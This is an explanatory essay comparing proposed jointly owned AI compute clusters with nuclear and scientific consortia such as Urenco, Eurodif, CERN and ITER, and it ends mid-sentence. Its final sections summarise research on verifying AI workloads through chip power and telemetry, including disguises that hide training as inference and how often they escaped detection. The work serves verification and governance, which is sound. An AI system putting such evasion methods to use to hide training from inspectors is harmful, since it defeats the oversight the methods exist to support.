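# How jointly owned AI clusters would differ from nuclear and scientific consortia

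## Enrichment plants, particle laboratories and the proposed joint AI cluster

A joint AI cluster is a large computing facility for artificial intelligence that several countries would own and govern together. Nobody has built one, but researchers and think tanks have published several designs since 2023. Some of these start from the worry that frontier AI (the most capable AI systems of the day) could give whoever controls it an overwhelming economic or military advantage, and that a single government might take that advantage for itself. Shared ownership is meant to prevent this.

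The proposed designs for joint AI clusters borrow from earlier consortia, which are organisations or companies through which several states, or owners from several states, jointly own and govern a facility. Governments have used them to pool money and authority over sensitive or costly technology, including uranium enrichment (Urenco and Eurodif), particle physics (CERN) and nuclear fusion (ITER). The country where a facility stands, the host state, controls the police and the army there, while its partners have a treaty or a shareholding. How well these protect the partners if the host decides to seize the facility depends a good deal on what the facility makes and what the partners can withhold. An AI cluster may be quite different from a uranium enrichment plant in both respects.

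### What an enrichment plant does

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope whose atoms split readily enough to sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. An enrichment plant raises the share of U-235. Most commercial power reactors run on fuel with around 3.5 per cent U-235, while the uranium in weapons is usually about 93 per cent U-235. These figures come from *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), an expert study for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world.

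The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so most plants separate them by weight. In a gas centrifuge, operators feed uranium hexafluoride gas into a cylinder that spins very fast. The heavier molecules tend to move towards the wall, and the gas nearer the centre, now slightly richer in U-235, flows on to the next centrifuge in a chain called a cascade. An older method, gaseous diffusion, pushes the same gas through porous nickel membranes. It needs over a thousand stages to reach reactor grade and uses huge amounts of electricity.

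The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material if the operator keeps feeding the enriched gas back in or connects the centrifuges into a longer chain. Enriching uranium to fuel grade is most of the work of making bomb material. For example, 1,000 kg of natural uranium contains 7 kg of U-235. Assuming for simplicity that the plant loses none of that, it has to remove 800 kg of U-238 to reach 3.5 per cent U-235, and only about 192 kg more to reach 93 per cent.

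Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). To turn F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, with U-235 fractions f, p and w, a plant needs

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x)).

If the plant leaves 0.3 per cent U-235 in its waste, producing one kilogram of 93 per cent uranium from natural uranium takes about 200 separative work units. About 126 of these go into making the intermediate product, some 29 kg of ordinary 3.5 per cent fuel. The IAEA group reached the same proportion, finding that six-tenths of the separative work for weapon-grade uranium is done at 3.5 per cent and nine-tenths at 20 per cent, the level of some research-reactor fuel. So a country with a commercial plant and a store of reactor fuel has done more than half the work towards bomb material without breaking any promise.

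### Four consortia

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up Urenco in 1971 under the Treaty of Almelo to develop the gas centrifuge together, mainly for commercial reasons. Each could have built plants for its own power stations, but not at a competitive cost. A German enrichment plant was also politically sensitive at the time, so the partners put the first German-owned capacity in the Netherlands. Today the British and Dutch governments each hold a third of the company, and two German electricity companies, E.ON and RWE, share the rest. The partners first planned equal stakes in every plant, moved in the mid-1970s to two-thirds for the host country and one-third for the others, then to 90 per cent national ownership, and eventually brought all the plants back under one owner. An intergovernmental committee oversees the political side, and the company divides design, manufacture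 and research among the three countries.

Eurodif, founded in 1973, had a simpler arrangement and one plant, in southern France, which ran from 1979 to 2012. Its founders were France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden; Sweden soon withdrew, and Iran took over its 10 per cent in 1975. The members wanted fuel for their own reactors, whereas Urenco sold mostly to outside customers. Each member's share of the output matched its share of the investment. All of them owned shares in the enterprise, but only France ran the site and had access to the secret diffusion membrane technology. When national reactor programmes slowed, Italy could not use the 23 per cent of output it had signed up for but still had to pay for it. Iran had the same problem and got most of its initial investment back. The French share grew, which by the IAEA group's account made the enterprise less multinational.

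CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva that produces no material for reactors or bombs. Its purpose, according to the Union of International Associations' *European Organization for Nuclear Research (CERN)*, is fundamental research in particle physics, which means building and running accelerators and detectors. Twelve European states signed its convention in 1953, and it came into force on 29 September 1954. According to CERN's *Our Member States*, 25 countries now run the organisation. Members have left without doing it much damage. Yugoslavia left in 1961, and Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. The members jointly own the laboratory and its large machines, and each contributes to the budget in proportion to its means.

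ITER is the youngest of the four and the most expensive to join. It is an experimental reactor, also in southern France, meant to show that fusion, the process that powers the sun, can supply energy on earth. China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed the founding agreement on 21 November 2006. According to ITER's *10 years ago*, it had taken seventeen years to settle a final design and four more to choose the site. ITER puts Europe's share of the construction cost at 45.6 per cent and that of each of the other six members at about 9.1 per cent. Members provide nine-tenths of these contributions as finished components and buildings rather than cash. All members share in the experimental results and any intellectual property.

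A host state that seized an enrichment plant would gain a route to nuclear weapons, whereas one that seized CERN would gain a particle collider. The two enrichment companies are therefore the most relevant precedents for any argument about restraint, but their origins make them slightly awkward to cite. The IAEA group concluded that neither was created for explicitly non-proliferation purposes, although both contributed to non-proliferation. The three Urenco governments did believe that multinational management, with political oversight by all three, would keep the technology and material from spreading, but saving money was a higher priority.

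### What an AI cluster does

An AI cluster is a building or campus full of AI chips, which are processors designed to do the huge numbers of simple multiplications that modern AI requires. Fast cabling links the chips so that thousands can work on a single calculation.

The largest such calculation is training, which produces a model. Developers begin with a network of billions of numbers, called weights, set at random. The chips run a stretch of text through the network to predict the next word, compare the prediction with the real word, and calculate whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have improved the prediction. They then adjust all the weights accordingly and repeat the process over trillions of words. In a later stage, developers give the model problems and reinforce the attempts that succeed. The finished model consists of its weights, stored in a very large file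 that anyone with a copy and enough chips can run.

Running a trained model is called inference. Each answer takes only a little computing power, or compute, but the total grows with the number of users. Fine-tuning briefly trains a finished model further, on examples that developers pick to teach it a speciality or change how it behaves. The same chips can train, fine-tune and run models, much as the same centrifuges can make fuel or bomb material.

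Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ operations and GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times more. He estimated that another such jump was possible by 2030. A data centre for that run would hold tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's widely used H100 and draw 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. The projection assumes that developers keep getting better models by using more compute, and Belfield says his case for international control would weaken if they did not.

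*Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives a sense of how far there was to go to reach that figure. It notes that the clusters then being built for companies such as OpenAI would each have over 100,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, while the European Union would spend at most €400 million on chips for one public "AI factory", enough for about 5,000.

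Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, estimated the hardware cost of a leading cluster at about $3 billion in 2025 and projected $20.6 billion for 2028. They projected that the cost of a single leading training run would rise from about $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion over the same period. They caution readers about the method, and other forecasts they list are several times higher. Their more durable point is that inference costs rise with the number of users in each country, so each country can pay for its own. Training costs the same whether a model serves one country or thirty, which gives countries a reason to share the cost.

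### The proposals for joint ownership

Two of the main proposals aim to stop any one country or company from controlling frontier AI alone, while two others aim mainly to let middle-sized countries afford it.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is the earliest and most drastic of the four proposals. It would make a single, highly secure facility the only place where anyone could lawfully develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but roughly it means AI that matches or beats people at most valuable work. Signatory states would make cloud-computing companies block every outside training run above a set size. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, so it would have covered models already on the market. Membership would be open to all countries, perhaps with the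 United States and China as early champions, and all signatories would share the benefits equitably. Only a narrower, vetted group would work on the most sensitive research. The paper proposes no ownership shares.

Hausenloy and his co-authors cite CERN and ITER as projects that keep control of a technology because the equipment sits in one place. But cost kept rivals from building a second CERN, so no ban was needed. Single companies build frontier clusters, so MAGIC, the proposed consortium, needs a worldwide ban. The proposal also offers little protection against its host state. It is mostly concerned with AI systems escaping human control or falling into the wrong hands outside, and its only safeguard against the host is to choose a neutral country, such as Singapore. The paper does not address political feasibility.

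The second design focuses on how power is distributed among governments. It comes from *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note that the research organisation Forethought published as unfinished work. One of the design's main aims is to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries important to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan, which makes most of those chips, would not be a founder, because its presence might keep China from joining later. Members would agree not to train models using more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval.

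The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries that keep to the rules, members or not, and the project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries and to companies. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies would get none. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

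The second half of that rule, which requires six of the nine founders to agree, matters more than it seems to. If countries buy all the shares on sale, the United States needs nearly every other founder, or some of the newcomers, to reach two-thirds. If companies buy them, those 23 per cent carry no votes. On the natural reading of the rule, the American share then becomes 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, which passes the threshold without anyone else's support, so only the founders' consent could block the United States. The draft treaty at the end of the same note omits that condition. The author expects many of the draft's specifics to be wrong, but as written, the shares alone would not reliably restrain the largest owner. The remaining checks are technical clauses that would give all the founders means to shut the data centres down and prevent any government from decrypting the weights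 by itself.

Forethought took the voting formula from Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed 12.5 points on top of the American vote, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. In return for this quick and favourable deal, it promised to renegotiate, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped its vote at 40 per cent. The AGI proposal is also provisional, with permanent terms to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will accept partners, and even a shrinking share. It is weaker evidence of restraint, since armed forces set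 up separate satellite systems and Intelsat never held the most dangerous version of its technology. Belfield prefers a similar project, a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, which he argues would be less prone to misuse than a purely national or corporate one.

The Oxford blueprint, by Abecassis and colleagues, several of them at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is for the countries that Forethought would make junior partners and others like them. It calls these countries "bridge powers", meaning states with real talent and money but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone. By its count, in October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 H100 chips and China 231,000, while the other six members of the G7 together had 79,000. A joint project would free its members from renting their AI from American or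 Chinese companies, which could cut them off. The blueprint leaves the founding members and their shares open, but points to CERN's system of proportional contributions. Each member would give money, chips, data or staff and receive access and licensing rights to match. Abecassis and colleagues expect that members with different interests would find it harder to withhold the technology from others than a single state would, but this is a side benefit, and the blueprint has no mechanism to stop a member from seizing a shared site.

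The Centre for Future Generations proposes a project with similar aims for Europe, in more institutional detail. The founding members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Later entrants could join a lower tier, with access to less sensitive research and no vote. The Centre estimates the cost at €30 to 35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. A board of government representatives would hold final control, and companies could advise and invest but not govern. This proposal has no ownership shares either, but it has a secure inner tier for dangerous research, and members could suspend or expel a country that passed on technology without permission. Its stated goals are trustworthy AI, European competitiveness and European security. The Centre worries far more about a foreign supplier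 or a spy than about a host government turning on its partners.

For the Oxford and European designs, CERN, ITER and Eurodif mainly show how partners with unequal budgets can divide a bill. Eurodif also shows how the arrangement weakens when some partners no longer need what they are paying for. MAGIC and the Forethought plan also need joint ownership to restrain an owner who wants out of the bargain, and of the four consortia only the two enrichment companies ever ran plants that a host might have wanted to seize for a weapon. The cost-sharing designs face this problem too, because Abecassis and colleagues expect their project to strengthen its members' armed forces, which nobody expected of a particle accelerator. Urenco's founders also came together chiefly to save money, and they still thought it necessary to give all three governments a say over where the plants went and who received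 the technology.

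## The five risks a nuclear consortium guards against, and how

In June 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, appointed a group of experts to consider whether countries could share the sensitive parts of the nuclear fuel industry instead of each building its own. The group, which reported to the IAEA the following February, judged joint plants by how reliably they would supply fuel and by how well they would keep nuclear weapons from spreading. On the spread of weapons it listed five risks, which exist at any enrichment plant, whether one country owns it or several:

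- Diversion: the operator secretly removes material, or enriches it further than declared, while the plant appears to run normally.
- Theft: terrorists, criminals or dishonest employees steal material that could go into a bomb.
- Spread of technology: designs or skills leave the plant and reach people who should not have them.
- Secret parallel programmes: a country uses the declared plant as cover for a hidden one.
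- Breakout: the host state openly takes the plant over. In the group's scenario it expels the foreign staff, leaves the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which ends the inspections that go with the treaty, and runs the plant for itself.

Breakout is the only one of these risks that happens openly. Close monitoring can reduce the others, but a host that breaks out no longer cares whether its partners can see what it is doing. Breakout also most closely resembles the concern behind the Forethought plan, that one government might seize a joint AI cluster.

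### Watching for secret misuse

Urenco's main policy committees, plant managers and operating staff all include people from its three founding countries, Goodby reports in *Internationalizing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. The IAEA group thought the risk of diversion depended mainly on this kind of involvement. A British engineer has little reason to help the Dutch government hide uranium from London, and the more deeply each country takes part in running the plant, the harder it is to hide anything. The group added that this holds only if the staff do not collude.

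Inspectors provide a separate check. The Treaty of Almelo, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971), commits the three governments to European or national controls on the nuclear material, plus any inspections each is obliged to accept from the IAEA. IAEA inspectors compare the uranium going in and out with the declared amounts. They can also enter the centrifuge halls at short notice to check that nobody is enriching beyond the declared level, and they work to deadlines, called timeliness goals, for detecting a diversion. Joint ownership helps them indirectly because it means fewer, larger plants, and they can give each one more attention on the same budget. It also helps against theft, since countries can guard one large site better than half a dozen scattered ones.

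A shared plant can make secret parallel programmes easier, because the host country has trained staff, a respectable reason to buy specialised parts, and a research programme. Traces of enriched uranium from the declared plant can also mask those from a hidden one. The Treaty of Almelo deals with this only in part. Article III bars the three governments from using centrifuges commercially outside the partnership, and a government that wants to start new commercial research must first offer it to the joint companies, which have four months to accept. Article VI forbids all three to use anything from the collaboration to help any country without nuclear weapons, including Germany and the Netherlands, to acquire them. Neither article bars a member from doing non-commercial centrifuge research on its own.

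Scheinman (2004), in *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, an essay first published in 1981, points out that none of the main nuclear consortia made its members give up their own efforts to develop the same technology. The main check on hidden plants is the IAEA's Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access to a country. It works equally well whether one country or several own the declared plant.

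### Who may receive the technology

Urenco's three partner governments control the spread of centrifuge technology through a Joint Committee. Each government has one vote and every decision must be unanimous, so any one of them can stop the other two from selling, licensing or building something it considers dangerous. The committee decides on any transfer of centrifuge information outside the three countries, any licence to use it there, and any export of equipment or material. It also approves the sites of major plants and the make-up of the joint companies, which must carry out its instructions. Managers and shareholders handle the commercial side.

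This worked in at least one important case. In 1975 West Germany contracted to sell Urenco's enriched uranium to Brazil. International safeguards covered the material, but the contract didn't limit how Brazil could extract and store the plutonium, another bomb material, that forms in reactor fuel as it burns. The Dutch government found this insufficient, and West Germany had to renegotiate with Brazil, which agreed to put any such plutonium into an acceptable international storage scheme. Scheinman, who describes the case, adds that the dispute did not disrupt Urenco's industrial work. He thought that joint ownership did little for non-proliferation by itself, and that the partners also had to control where the product went.

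Eurodif kept its technology from spreading by leaving it under French control. The other members invested in return for a claim on the fuel and some of the orders for less sensitive equipment. The IAEA group considered this the better model for non-proliferation but expected it to attract only countries that wanted fuel and accepted being kept away from the technology. But when diffusion became outdated and Eurodif had to move to centrifuges, the other shareholders could not see a detailed assessment of the technical risks and had to rely on France's confidential one. The group advised that the Urenco model suits partners who already have their own know-how, and the Eurodif model suits those who mostly do not.

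Eurodif kept Italy and Iran from learning how to enrich uranium, but it did very little to limit the host, France, which had the site, the staff, the technology and, under a deal agreed in principle in 1980, a 51 per cent share. In 2005 the IAEA group still listed France among the countries with enrichment plants outside IAEA safeguards. The weak limits on the host did not make much difference to the spread of weapons, because France already had them, but they would matter a great deal to the smaller partners in an AI cluster. If the cluster stood in the United States and American staff ran it with American technology, the United States would be in France's position, and the other owners would have roughly the protection that Belgium had in Eurodif.

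### When the host takes over

The IAEA group saw the division of labour as Urenco's main defence against breakout. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, each of the three national companies could design, build and run centrifuge plants alone. A reorganisation in 1993 concentrated plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands and centrifuge research in Germany. The group thought that dividing expertise like this, combined with close oversight, could make a breakout by one country "extremely difficult".

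Its more detailed account is less reassuring. If a country left Urenco, a new national company could take over the plant on its soil and keep it running. The company would struggle to make centrifuges for new capacity and rebuild the research. That would hurt a company that wanted to grow over the next twenty years, but a government that wanted a bomb could use the centrifuges it already had. The group noted that the machines needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb would fit in a good-sized conference room. Urenco had operated for two decades before the 1993 division, so the division cannot explain restraint in those years.

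The division has since changed. By 2005, Urenco and the French company Areva had put centrifuge research and manufacture into a joint venture, and Areva wanted to replace its old diffusion plant with Urenco's process, according to the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (2005). France would then depend on a supplier it did not control alone, at least for new machines. That is an improvement on Eurodif, where the host held all the technology.

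The withdrawal clause in the Treaty of Almelo gives the partners some warning before one of them leaves. Since July 1981, when the treaty had been in force for ten years, any government has been able to withdraw on one year's notice. The three would then negotiate the consequences. Until they agreed on new terms, the departing country would still have to protect the secrets, accept safeguards and honour the ban on weapons use.

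The treaty offers much less protection against a host that leaves without following its rules. A government can take a dispute to arbitrators, whose ruling is final, but any other party can block this by objecting on security grounds, as a host that had just seized an enrichment plant presumably would.

Beyond the treaty, the partners can retaliate. The IAEA group expected a breakout, at a minimum, to alienate the partners, possibly provoke some retaliation, and alert other governments. It hoped the alert would come within the three months needed to act. It suggested that future hosts might give up their right to leave the NPT, agree that inspections would continue whatever happened, or promise to return equipment obtained through the consortium. It wanted the partners, the IAEA, the other NPT members and the UN Security Council all to have procedures ready, and warned that these would fail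 unless governments acted with determination. Scheinman thinks the political threshold is much higher for a government that breaks a commitment to co-owners than for one that misuses its own plant. This is plausible, but he gives no example of a host that came close to breaking such a commitment and then held back.

Richard Nephew, a former US deputy special envoy for Iran, and Patrick Clawson think planners should give this protection no weight. They wrote *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma* for the Washington Institute in 2025, after American negotiators had reportedly offered Iran a regional consortium. They advise planners to assume that the government could later seize any plant in Iran and use it for a breakout, whoever runs it at first and whatever legal or financial restrictions apply. Foreign staff would not change this, and Iran might take them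 hostage. Iran invested over $1 billion as a Eurodif shareholder, but it never received its tenth of the fuel and waited until 1991 for France to repay it. Its officials now say they cannot rely on foreign suppliers alone.

Nephew and Clawson also describe a "black box" plant, where the host provides the site but foreigners keep the technology to themselves. Urenco's plant in the United States works this way. A host in this arrangement would struggle to copy or repair the machines, though by Nephew and Clawson's reasoning it could still seize them.

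Nephew and Clawson's advice is compatible with the IAEA group's more favourable view. A consortium may well make seizure less likely, but it does not change how much enrichment capacity the host would have after seizing the plant. Nephew and Clawson plan for a seizure when they distrust the host, whereas the Dutch government would deserve more trust. Members of a joint AI cluster could apply the same test when they choose a site, by asking what the host could do with the chips and weights there if it locked everyone else out.

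### The argument from precedent

Put into steps, the case for treating these consortia as models for AI is:

1. The protections at Urenco and Eurodif reduced the five risks.
2. They did so because of identifiable features of enrichment technology, for example that the product is a material that inspectors can weigh and sample, and that few countries can build the machines.
3. An AI cluster shares those features.
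4. So joint ownership would protect the partners in an AI cluster too.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most look to the IAEA, the arms-control treaties or the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, rather than to jointly owned enrichment companies. Their writers usually justify the comparison by the scale of the possible harm and the mix of civilian and military uses. They also concede large differences, since AI is mostly software, develops faster and is led by private companies, and governments disagree about its dangers.

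Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful despite these differences. It gives researchers concepts for thinking about rivalry between states, helps them see what is unlikely to work, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. These uses don't require the two technologies to be very similar, but the argument for joint clusters does, because it tries to transfer an institution from one to the other.

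Critics usually dispute that AI shares the relevant features of nuclear technology. It is also doubtful that the nuclear protections worked, and if they didn't, the similarity hardly matters.

Nuclear consortia have a poor record of preventing the spread of technology. *Rethinking Multinational Consortia* (Pollack, 2011) responds to the physicist Frank von Hippel's proposal to put all enrichment plants under multinational control, with Urenco as the example. Pollack asks whether there has been a bigger disaster for non-proliferation than Urenco. He lists Brazil, Iraq, Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea as unintended beneficiaries of its technology, which reached some of them through A.Q. Khan's theft of centrifuge designs. He also traces North Korea's plutonium extraction technology to Eurochemic, a consortium in Belgium that extracted plutonium from used fuel and published its plant blueprints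 and operating results in open reports.

This criticism is partly unfair to the consortia. Scheinman explains that Eurochemic's members set it up as a training centre, so it was meant to spread the technology among them. National programmes leak as well, and nobody can know whether three separate centrifuge projects would have leaked less than Urenco did. Still, the IAEA group counted wider access to know-how as a disadvantage of the Urenco model.

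The IAEA group describes breakout as a scenario and gives no real example. Neither Scheinman nor Nephew and Clawson name a host that ever tried to seize a jointly owned enrichment plant. Unless some host was tempted, the lack of known attempts is not evidence that joint ownership prevents breakout. France and Britain already had nuclear weapons, so they did not need to seize a plant to get them. The other hosts, Germany and the Netherlands, were allies of their co-owners.

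Even on a generous count, the consortium's record is weak evidence about the risk of seizure. Two countries over fifty-odd years make about a hundred years in which a seizure could have happened and did not. By a standard rule of thumb, if an event has not occurred in n trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n per trial, at 95 per cent confidence. Here that limit is 3 per cent a year, or roughly one chance in four over a decade. Hardly anyone would believe that the Dutch government was ever so likely to seize the plant at Almelo, but that is because of what people know about Dutch politics and alliances, and the consortium's record adds almost nothing to it.

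Comparing Urenco with national plants does not support the claim either. In 2005 the IAEA group also listed enrichment plants under safeguards in Argentina, Brazil and Japan. No consortium of states owned those plants, and none of the three countries has broken out. Inspection, alliances or lack of interest could explain the absence of breakout at Urenco just as well as joint ownership. The group regarded safeguards and export controls as the primary technical barriers to proliferation, and consortia as a complement to them.

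Another objection is that consortia can make things worse, because managers can use joint ownership to justify building risky plants sooner if it seems to solve the proliferation problem. Scheinman took this seriously. He answered that countries sharing the losses will examine the timing more carefully than a single government seeking prestige, and that joint ownership was only meant to be one part of a wider set of rules. No such wider set of rules exists for AI, so the designers of a joint cluster cannot rely on the second part of his answer.

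Both enrichment consortia began as commercial partnerships between countries that already had good relations, rather than as non-proliferation measures. Scheinman thought that such an institution is only as strong as the agreement beneath it, and he was unsure whether the experience of rich, similar, technologically advanced countries would apply to a more varied group.

The Brazilian contract remains the best evidence for joint ownership, because one partner's objection changed what another partner did. Those partners were friendly governments that wanted to keep working together. The nine allies in the Forethought plan come fairly close to those conditions, except for the one with 52 per cent of the shares. MAGIC does not come as close, because its possible early champions include the United States and China.

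## Telling permitted use from forbidden use

A technology is dual use if it serves both civilian purposes and military or otherwise harmful ones. Some dual-use facilities do harmless work but could do harmful work if their owners ran them differently. Others do work that is useful for both purposes without any change.

The operator of an enrichment plant mostly has to run it differently to make bomb material, because reactor fuel cannot cause a nuclear explosion. Users can mostly misuse an AI cluster without such a change. A model that finds a serious flaw in a hospital's software does the same work whether the user wants to repair the flaw or exploit it. The contrast isn't perfect, because making reactor fuel already completes part of the work of making bomb material, and some misuse of AI does involve a change, as when a developer retrains a cautious model into a reckless one. Permitted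 use is easiest to distinguish at CERN, whose accelerators have little direct military use and whose convention rules out work for military requirements.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary, objects to copying the IAEA, first of all because AI has much broader uses than nuclear technology. Weapons are the most important political use of nuclear technology, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses in almost every industry. The commentary also argues that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance. That is a fair description of bombs, but uranium enrichment is gradual too, and inspectors can police it because it is measured on a scale on which a limit can be set.

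### How inspectors catch misuse at an enrichment plant

If an operator tells the IAEA that its plant enriches uranium to at most 5 per cent, inspectors have three main ways to check.

The oldest is a material balance, which is bookkeeping for uranium. For any period,

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant receives 1,000 kg of natural uranium, containing 7 kg of U-235, and turns it into 125 kg of 3.5 per cent fuel and 875 kg of waste at 0.3 per cent. The fuel contains 4.375 kg of U-235 and the waste 2.625 kg, for a total of 7 kg. Inspectors weigh the cylinders, sample the contents and compare the totals. The totals never agree perfectly, because scales and samples have errors and some uranium stays in the pipes, so inspectors look for a gap larger than these causes could produce.

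If an operator brings in undeclared uranium and takes out undeclared product, the accounting records won't show it, but short-notice visits to the cascade halls can catch it. Inspectors look for pipework that differs from the design on file, or extra points where someone could feed gas in or draw it off. Between visits, instruments at some plants continuously weigh the cylinders and measure the enrichment of the gas in the pipes.

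The third method is to wipe surfaces with cotton cloths. Tiny amounts of gas escape when workers connect and disconnect equipment, leaving particles that a laboratory can analyse one at a time. In January 2023, samples from Iran's Fordow plant contained particles of uranium enriched to 83.7 per cent, although Iran had declared a maximum of 60. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations. The analysis couldn't establish whether that was true, but it forced Iran to explain the result.

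The limits themselves are conventions. The IAEA (2026), in a report on its inspections in Iran, defines highly enriched uranium as 20 per cent U-235 or more, but uranium doesn't change abruptly at that point. An operator who reaches 20 per cent has done most of the work towards weapon grade, and had already done more than half of it at ordinary fuel grade. Some submarines and research reactors also run on highly enriched uranium, so crossing the limit doesn't prove intent to build a bomb.

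The limit is still useful because everyone who measures a sample gets about the same number, and a bomb-maker has to go far above 5 per cent, while a supplier of ordinary reactor fuel doesn't. Inspectors can therefore enforce it without knowing what the operator intends.

### Three hard cases for an AI rule

A joint cluster would need some measure that works the same way. The obvious candidates are the total compute a job uses, whether the chips are training a model or running one, who the user is, and the content of the request.

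Attackers and defenders both do vulnerability research, the search for flaws in software. Both run a finished model and neither necessarily needs much compute, so the amount of compute they use may not distinguish them. The user's identity would separate a bank's security team from a known criminal gang, but the main users of a joint cluster would include member governments, some of which both defend and attack networks. A request for code to shut down a particular power station would expose a careless attacker, but a request to check a program for memory errors could come from either side. The difference appears later, when the user either tells the software's maker about the flaw or keeps it secret.

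Permitted and forbidden uses are slightly easier to tell apart in population analytics. A health ministry might link phone locations, clinic visits and home addresses to trace an outbreak, and an interior ministry could use the same links to find out who went to a banned meeting. Measuring compute doesn't help here either, but knowing who the user is does, because the owners could admit the health ministry and refuse the interior ministry. They couldn't stop the health ministry from passing on its results, though. AI Frontiers' commentary recommends leaving oversight to bodies like those that already regulate medicines or civil aviation. A health-data regulator would be better placed than a cluster inspector to follow the results, but only if a repressive government let its own regulator interfere.

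In the last case, the owners test and approve a general model, and one member then fine-tunes it in private. The member might train it on its country's legal code or on records of successful cyber attacks. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than the original training, so the limits in the MAGIC and Forethought plans, which target large training runs, would normally not cover it. The content of the data would show whether the use is permitted, but the member may have good reasons not to show it to the others. The remaining distinction, between training and running a model, does apply here.

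In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) mostly set such small jobs aside and concentrate on work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, partly because checking anything smaller would mean intruding on ordinary computing. They think states could eventually check many kinds of rule at that scale, including compulsory safety tests and a halt to the development of a model that poses unmanageable risks. They concede that a frontier model may not need large-scale use to be dangerous, and that small AI systems may often be enough for narrow military purposes. They also treat the choice of rules as a separate, unsolved problem, so inspectors could enforce a rule that does little to reduce the danger it was meant to address.

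### Checking what the chips are doing

Researchers have made quick progress on telling training from inference. During training a chip regularly stops to update the model's weights, which it never does when it only runs the model. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. An inspector would own the sensor, so the operator couldn't simply report false readings.

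Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. They tested software on each disguise after giving it examples of the others, and it detected three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. The fourth used low-rank adaptation, a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, and hid the updates among long stretches of ordinary inference. The software detected it only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, but adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98 per cent. The four disguises slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent, but a government that only wants to fine-tune a model could easily accept that delay.

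*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a method that uses only readings Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, power and memory use, which reveal nothing about the data or the weights. Its accuracy was 98.2 per cent across nine types of chip, but 43 to 87 per cent on the hardest disguised jobs. It misclassified about 3 per cent of honest work as training. If those errors fell evenly across a cluster of 100,000 chips, some 3,000 would look suspicious at any moment. The method also requires chips whose readings the operator can't alter, and Baker and colleagues list such security features among the technical problems not yet fully solved.

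A single meter on the building's power supply would be much simpler to install. Chips that train one model together compute and then exchange results about once a second, so the power use of the whole cluster rises and falls in rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham searched for this rhythm in simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). They detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Their best disguise, which varied the amount of work in each step, escaped detection for a full day in 13 per cent of runs but needed 93 per cent more compute for the same quality of model.

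Nobody has yet tested the method on measurements from a real cluster, and other regular workloads could cause false alarms. It would also do little to detect private fine-tuning, because it looks for one dominant run on top of background work. In the simulation, the honest data centre's background work already included four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs.

None of these methods measures how much work a cluster has done in total, which is what a material balance would do. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tried to infer that from energy use, assuming that the declared work really took place. The hidden work that an energy bill cannot rule out is at most

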